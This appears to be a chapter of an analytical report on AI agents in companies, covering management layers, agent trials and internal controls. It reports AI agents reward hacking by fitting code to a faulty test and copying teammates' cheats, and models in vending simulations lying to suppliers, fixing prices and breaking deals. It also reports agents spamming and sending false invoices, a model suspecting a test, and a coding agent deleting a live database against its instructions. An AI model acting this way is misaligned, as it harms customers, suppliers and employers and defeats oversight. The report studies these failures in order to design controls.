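Banerjee and colleagues also ask which layer of managers is most exposed to replacement. Replacing a manager saves the most at the top, where pay is highest, but it is also hardest there because senior people carry the most responsibility. Suppose the savings at the top, middle and bottom are 9, 4 and 1, and the feasibility of replacement is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives 0.9, 2 and 0.9, so the middle is the most exposed. Other numbers could give a different answer, and Banerjee and colleagues assume this pattern in their model without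 deriving it.

### Which agency problems go away

If developers can train AI agents not to shirk, a firm can do without the bonuses and promotion contests it uses to get effort from people. It also loses these incentives as tools, since it can't withhold a bonus from an agent that does a job badly.

Badly specified goals remain a problem. If the pump maker tells a clerk to close every claim within 24 hours, the clerk will probably guess that the company doesn't want to pay for pumps it never sold. An agent may approve every open claim at 23 hours to meet the deadline. People game measures too, but they usually risk embarrassment or dismissal if caught.

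Shared errors become a bigger problem when copies check one another. Suppose a firm's agents make 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the workers' mistakes, about two mistakes get through. But if the reviewer is a copy that misreads the catalogue the same way the workers do, all 20 may get through, and adding a second and third copy won't help. Shared errors are easier for a human supervisor to find, because a close look at one order can reveal a mistake that every copy has made, whereas separate mistakes by 20 people have to be found one by one. It is hard, though, to check that order before the copies have placed all the others.

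### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80 percent of that total used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

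Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which had a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

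| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are hard to dismiss, because Vaid often changed only one line of what the agents saw. For example, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they read that passing code is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A routine description of how the system worked was enough to make agents more likely to break an explicit rule.

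The reviewer in the last row used the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good news for supervision by copies, since a model may be able to recognise a violation that it would commit itself, even if it cannot spot a mistake that comes from its own ignorance. But catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. Of the 172 workers who then saw it in the record, 59 cheated too. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission, and that even a rejected one shows a method for passing the test. After a manager rejects an agent's bad work, it therefore still matters which other agents can read it.

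Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent when it was labeled accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Replacing an agent may therefore work better than correcting it, at least if the replacement does not inherit the whole conversation.

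Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the final figure to 12 percent. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

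Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so a firm can't safely choose a developer by reputation. Every task in Vaid's own experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Nobody knows yet how often a first cheat turns up in ordinary business work, or whether a purchasing agent would copy another agent's false invoice. The results do show that testing one agent alone can badly underestimate how much a team of the same agents will cheat.

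### Layers, spans and entry-level jobs in 2025 and 2026

The best measurements of hierarchy predate most firms' use of AI agents. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to estimate the number of layers in more than 3,100 US public companies. The average company had ten layers, and companies became flatter after adopting AI. Companies with more layers had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance, so flattening involves a trade-off. An earlier study by Babina and colleagues, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, also associated AI investment with fewer middle managers and senior staff, and with a larger share of junior staff. Neither pattern proves that AI caused the change, since a company may adopt AI while reorganising for other reasons.

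Gallup found that the average number of people per manager in the United States rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. But the median stayed at five to six, and Harter attributes much of the rise in the average to an increase in teams of 25 or more. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that among 8,500 small businesses that use the payroll company Gusto, the number of workers per manager rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the increase. These figures also count only people, so a manager with six employees and 40 AI agents is recorded as managing six.

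Evidence on middle managers is mixed. US job postings for them were about 42 percent lower in late 2025 than at their April 2022 peak, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs cited in Yahoo Finance's *Middle managers have the jobs AI still can't do* (2026). Yet *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that middle managers were still a growing share of the US workforce in May 2025. Both can be true, because firms that advertise few openings may be keeping the managers they have. In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41 percent of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*), but companies cut layers for many reasons.

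Announcements of cuts to middle management have been more dramatic than the measured changes. In August 2025, *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) listed Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among companies removing layers of middle managers. The research firm Gartner had forecast that by 2026 one company in five would use AI to eliminate more than half of its middle-management jobs. In June 2026, Goldman's article still described the trend as far from mainstream and concentrated in technology-minded companies. Meta has partly changed direction. After a year of telling managers to write code, it began asking some engineers in an important AI division if they wanted to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*).

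Entry-level jobs show clearer signs of decline, at least in the United States. Ide and Talamàs cite job-posting data showing that openings for office jobs that need little knowledge fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while openings for executives rose. They read this as a sign that firms treat AI as a basic co-worker. The effect probably depends on the type of work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that managers will choose AI over an extra junior for standardised tasks but not for complex ones.

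If firms employ fewer juniors now, they could have fewer people who can supervise agents later, because a claims manager usually learns to spot odd claims by first handling hundreds of ordinary ones. Wider spans of control add to the problem, since a manager with 12 direct reports has less time to coach each of them than a manager with six. Fortune's article on the "megamanager" (2026) lists coaching and mentoring for early-career staff among the first things to be dropped.

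## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, without a person approving each decision. Many of the agents' failures came from a lack of skill, such as paying too much for stock, and newer models may make fewer of them. Others were failures of governance, in which an agent lied to a supplier, fixed prices with a rival or let a customer talk it into a terrible deal, and nothing in the business stopped it. More skill won't necessarily prevent these, since skill at bargaining may also make an agent a better liar.

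### A year with a simulated vending machine

Many of these trials come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Without human help, it finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine from storage and collects the cash. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

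In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the vending-machine benchmark with $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead with just over $8,000 when Futurism covered the benchmark early in the year, so the top score has roughly doubled. That is still about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. The best models work at a steady rate all year and buy their stock cheaply, and both skills seem to be improving.

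Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the low score. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently in a real shop, which makes all the results harder to interpret.

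Andon Labs also reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
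| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In one run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that these lower prices were what the distributor had charged. In another, it claimed to be paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie saved 35 cents a can.

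The most profitable model in the table is also the one that never lied, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well. But conduct doesn't improve steadily as models get better at business. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices and earned less than Opus 5. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had also reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than earlier Claude models. A company that chooses a model by its sales figures could unknowingly get one that behaves worse.

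The instructions encourage some of this by telling the agent that its final bank balance is the only measure of its performance, which few companies would say to a human buyer. An agent with a broader goal might lie less. Still, lying to suppliers was already a poor way to do the job, and the agents' notes show that some of it was deliberate. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

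### Agents that trade with one another

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran it with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which wrote to one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

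All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it undercut them by cutting its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

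These agents were not unusual. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

In the United States, competitors who agree on a minimum price break the law even if one of them cheats on the agreement. A better model might keep such an agreement going longer, which would increase its owner's profits and the harm to customers. The owner might not find out, since a manager who looked only at the accounts would see healthy margins.

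It is unclear how much of this would happen outside a simulation. Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts that misconduct is harmless just because a model knows it is in a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

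In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation, some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Newer models may favour the first offer less. If they don't, businesses will have a reason to let their agents send offers before anyone has checked them.

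### Project Vend

In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old. It researched products on the web, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Under its instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

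Claudius, the AI agent that ran Anthropic's store, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, and it had what The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis. A more capable model might be fooled by customers less often. But the store also had no rule against selling below cost, which would have prevented below-cost sales whatever customers said.

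For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers and added other agents, including a chief executive. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, according to Anthropic's combined figures for all locations. Because the model, instructions, tools and roles changed together, nobody can tell which made the difference, as *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) notes. Knowing would be useful because a company can buy a better model but has to design its own roles and procedures.

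The shop became profitable but could still be fooled. The Decoder reports that manipulation and legal problems remained in the second phase. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts another office trial, in which reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an agent into giving away its whole stock and the business went bankrupt. Customers in both trials had little to gain beyond free snacks and a good story. Professional fraudsters would have more reason to keep trying, and they wouldn't publish what they did.

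### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna got a company credit card, internet access and $100,000 to design the shop, choose the goods and hire staff, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop had a three-year lease and was meant to make a profit. Andon Labs legally employs the staff. They greet customers and restock shelves, while Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

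Luna also has a group of people it calls a Board. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post the agent wrote, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks the Board about broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertain strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened later.

Most of the early mistakes were failures of skill. KTVU reported errors in staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes more serious problems. It says that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, surveilled its staff and, because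 of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

In August, Luna, the AI store manager, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and first needed a reminder. According to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. People were therefore involved before and after the decision, although newspapers called it the first time an AI had fired a person. Better memory would fix part of the problem, but so would a payroll system without AI that flagged every late arrival.

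Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, five months after opening, Slashdot's summary of a visit by the news site SFGATE described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reported losses but said the staff were content. By December, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a tablet in the shop with $26,247.21 on a button. KQED doesn't explain the number, but if it is what remains of the $100,000, Luna has spent about three quarters of the money.

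Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm to run. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, when novelty probably helped business a good deal. According to Fortune (2026), Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Agents seem able to do most of the separate tasks of running a small shop, but Luna's results suggest that choosing what to sell and remembering past decisions are harder.

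### Businesses started from nothing

Other trials have given agents only some money and a computer, without the shop and staff that Luna had. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The business gained five users and no revenue. Its cash fell by about $100, and the reported loss was $447.

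Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. According to its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), none earned anything. The agents spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on computing. Most were idle for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight, so an agent that can work without pause won't necessarily do so.

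Some of the other agents did harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then switched to a payment service and sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Before that, an email company had stopped the spam, and one recipient had complained in public. Blocking Qwen's email was not enough, because it still had the same goal and soon found another way to reach people. Real people received these invoices, so it is hard to dismiss the lies in Vending-Bench as something agents only do in games.

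The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had clearer rules and stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the agents had bank accounts, debit cards and websites, and could start more agents. They could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

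All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, including permit reports for builders and funeral programmes, but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. With so few sales in 77 hours, the ranking is weak evidence of which model would do best over a year.

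The agents' requests for help are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon finished tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, which Fable 5.2 refused to do. These forms are designed for people, so an honest agent has to stop and ask for help. A ranking of independence based on how rarely agents ask for help would put Neon first, partly because it entered false information.

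### Paid projects and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether agents can do work that a client has already chosen, whereas running a business also requires deciding what to do. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

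Such a large improvement in a little over a year is strong evidence that many failures of skill are temporary. But the model with the highest score on freelance projects came twelfth at running a vending machine, while GPT-6 Astra, which scored about half as high on the projects, came second. So far, the ability to carry out a project seems to be a poor guide to the ability to run a business.

The index also relies on people to check the work. Suppose a company orders 100 similar projects from Fable 5.2. It can expect about 41 good ones, but it has to inspect all 100 to find them. If an inspection costs $50, each usable project costs about $122 to verify. That may still be cheap for a film or a building design, but not for a product description.

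### From a vending machine to a large firm

A large firm would differ from these businesses in ways that could make the agents look better or worse. The trials usually gave one agent control over ordering, pricing, records and correspondence. A large company divides these jobs, so one clerk orders the parts and another approves the invoice. Claudius might have sold far fewer tungsten cubes if an ordinary finance department had overseen it. An agent's mistakes would therefore probably get through less often in a well-run company than they did in the trials.

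These experiments probably understate how much damage a mistake could do. None of the 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench could easily lose much more than its $1,000 budget, and the worst lost $503. An agent inside an established company can damage what the company already has, as a coding agent did when it deleted data at PocketOS. Small samples can also miss rare disasters. Even if none of 15 businesses has one, the true rate could be as high as 18 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

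None of the real trials has tested a company without people. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff, reviews the hardest decisions and can answer complaints, so suppliers and workers are dealing with an ordinary company that uses an agent as its manager. Their willingness to work with Luna is weak evidence of how they would treat a company managed by an agent under Delaware's draft bill.

Results from small shops apply best to large firms where size makes little difference. An agent can invent a competitor's quote for $1 million of steel as easily as for a can of soda. Bigger deals get more scrutiny, but a large firm makes thousands of small ones that nobody reviews. An existing company could provide the most useful further evidence by planting false records among its agents' work and measuring how long its usual checks take to find them.

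## Which internal controls work at machine speed

How much a faulty agent can cost an established company depends heavily on how long the fault runs before something stops it.

### A race between damage and response

When an agent repeats a mistake, a simple formula gives the damage:

loss = wrong actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

If an agent places 50 wrong orders a minute and each wastes its full $20 price, the company loses $1,000 a minute.

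| Control | Minutes until stopped | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person reviews the orders after eight hours | 480 | $480,000 |
| An automatic stop after two minutes | 2 | $2,000 |
| A pre-set spending limit of $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |

The spending limit works even if nobody notices a mistake, because it halts the agent after 50 orders whether they are right or wrong. This means it also interrupts legitimate work. If the agent normally places $480,000 of good orders in an eight-hour shift, a $1,000 limit would halt it after one minute every day. A limit high enough for a normal shift would allow the whole $480,000 loss. Finer limits, such as one for each part, are more useful. If the $480,000 normally covers 200 different parts, at about $2,400 each, an agent that kept reordering the same part would reach a $3,000 limit for that part after three minutes.

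The formula assumes that every wrong action does about the same damage. But an agent that deletes the customer records does nearly all its damage in one action, and stopping it a minute later prevents almost none of it. A control that limits the damage from many small mistakes can therefore be useless against a single large one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities trading has the longest record of business at machine speed. Most trading programs are much simpler than AI agents, but they also act faster than people can check.

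Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

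1. Knight's order router took each customer order and sent it to the market as one or more smaller orders. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
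3. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
4. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old code. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that they were complete, but this information did not reach the router.
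5. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.
6. While trading continued, staff tried to repair the router by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

By the end, 212 small customer orders had produced 4 million trades. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short a net $3.15 billion in 74 others. It had made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 on each. These figures fit the formula only roughly, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed these positions.

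The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million cap that could have prevented most of this, but Knight had not connected the cap to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

The SEC thought that a second technician's check, or proper use of the 97 emails, could have prevented the episode. Both measures depend on catching this particular mistake, whereas a working cap would also have limited the damage from errors nobody had foreseen. Knight could have learned this in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data in live trading, but it fixed only that problem.

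### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure, the SEC's market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The European Union has more detailed rules for investment firms that use trading algorithms, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

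| | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before each order | Reject orders that exceed total credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates | Block orders outside set prices, values or sizes, cap the number of messages, and switch a strategy off after a set number of repeats |
| Stop function | No separate requirement | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
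| Testing | Review the controls at least once a year | Test away from live systems before launch, and test every year at twice the recent peak volume |
| Named responsibility | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | A designated person authorises each launch or major update, and the firm records who made and approved each change |

A rule like this doesn't guarantee that the controls exist. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the US rule. Its reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the error had already cost.

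The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". Its non-binding guidance distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it or avoid it by splitting the order. A soft block, set at a lower threshold, gives a warning that the trader may override.

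ESMA also expects firms to add up the smaller orders a program sends to fill a customer order and compare the total with the original. A check like that would have caught Knight's error, because the total soon exceeded what customers had ordered.

### When each firm is in control but the market is not

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, Hadfield and Koh's example of machine speed, shows a problem that controls inside one firm cannot solve. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the US regulators' report. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

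Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. With a target of 9 percent of volume, the program would be able to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those 27,000, although almost no new buying had taken place.

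Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. These firms kept their own risk low, which left too few buyers. The crash could therefore happen without the firms losing control of their programs.

Many firms also had their own rules for pausing. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (Misunderstood Finance, 2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but a market can run out of buyers if many withdraw together. The exchange steadied the futures market by imposing a five-second pause on everyone at once. Individual shares took longer to recover, and US exchanges then began a trial of five-minute pauses for any covered share whose price moved 10 percent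 within five minutes.

The same thing could happen in ordinary business. Suppose 300 manufacturers use similar purchasing agents, and all the agents read that a port may close. Each agent doubles its order for bearings while staying well within its spending limit, and the suppliers run out. Each manufacturer's controls have worked, and no manufacturer can fix the shortage by tightening its own limits. These companies buy directly from their suppliers, so there is no exchange that could pause the orders.

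### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Trading is unusually easy to control because every order has a price and a quantity in a standard format, and all of a firm's orders pass through a few systems where it can check them. AI agents also send emails, fill in forms and run commands, and the content of these actions may not show how much they could cost the firm.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the company's system when some login details did not match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting the volume, which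 was stored with Railway, the company's cloud provider.

The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds and with one command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People were arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Railway later recovered the data, which both companies confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

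The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. But the deletion itself shows that a written instruction is not a pre-set limit, because nothing stops the agent from breaking it. In Vaid's experiments, agents also broke an explicit rule against cheating.

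### Asking a person first

If someone at PocketOS had seen a request to delete the live database, they would probably have refused it. Human approval can prevent a single disastrous action, which an alarm or a stop switch usually cannot.

Human approval works badly for large numbers of small actions. If a person needs 30 seconds to read an order, a company whose agent places 50 a minute would need 25 people who did nothing else, or it would have to slow the agent to the speed of its reviewers. Reviewers may also stop reading. Someone who has approved 500 correct orders in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and an approval given out of habit adds delay but little safety. The 97 emails at Knight are a related case, since staff had no reason to think those messages mattered.

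Approval is more useful when requests are rare and saying yes takes some effort. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. Crane wants cloud providers to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example through a text message to the owner.

Suppose the Ohio pump maker requires approval only for orders above $5,000, and five of the night's 252 orders qualify. At five minutes per order, reviewing them takes the purchasing manager 25 minutes, compared with 21 hours for all 252. Those five orders wait until morning, which hardly matters because the parts are for next quarter. But the threshold won't catch the errors if the agent misreads a catalogue of cheap parts, so the company needs other controls for the remaining 247 orders.

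A person's approval doesn't necessarily change how the law treats an action. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, a trade still counts as algorithmic under EU rules if a program chose its price, timing or quantity, even if a trader then authorised it. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which do not currently include trading algorithms.

### Checking a sample

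Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything, and it works well for the shared mistakes that copies of an agent tend to make. Suppose 30 percent of the pump maker's orders come from catalogues that list parts by the box, and the agent misreads all of them. A random sample of 20 orders would miss the problem less than once in 1,000 times. But if only one of the 252 orders is wrong, the same sample has an 8 percent chance of including it.

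Timing matters more than sample size. If the manager checks 20 orders at eight in the morning, she will almost certainly find the misread catalogues, but by then the agent will have placed every order. She could instead start the agent earlier in the afternoon and check its first ten orders before she goes home. If those ten are typical, she has a 97 percent chance of finding the problem before the agent places the other 242. Under the EU's trading rules, firms should likewise launch new algorithms with cautious limits and watch them more closely at first.

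A company can also have ordinary software compare every order with a second set of records. The European Commission requires trading firms to reconcile their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others. The pump maker could compare its orders with suppliers' confirmations and with the number of parts it used last quarter. These comparisons will not prevent the first mistakes, but they can find mistakes too small for any limit to catch.

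### Limits and permissions

A pre-set limit is the best protection against a flood of small mistakes if the company sets it up properly. The trading rules and Knight's failure suggest that several details are easy to get wrong.

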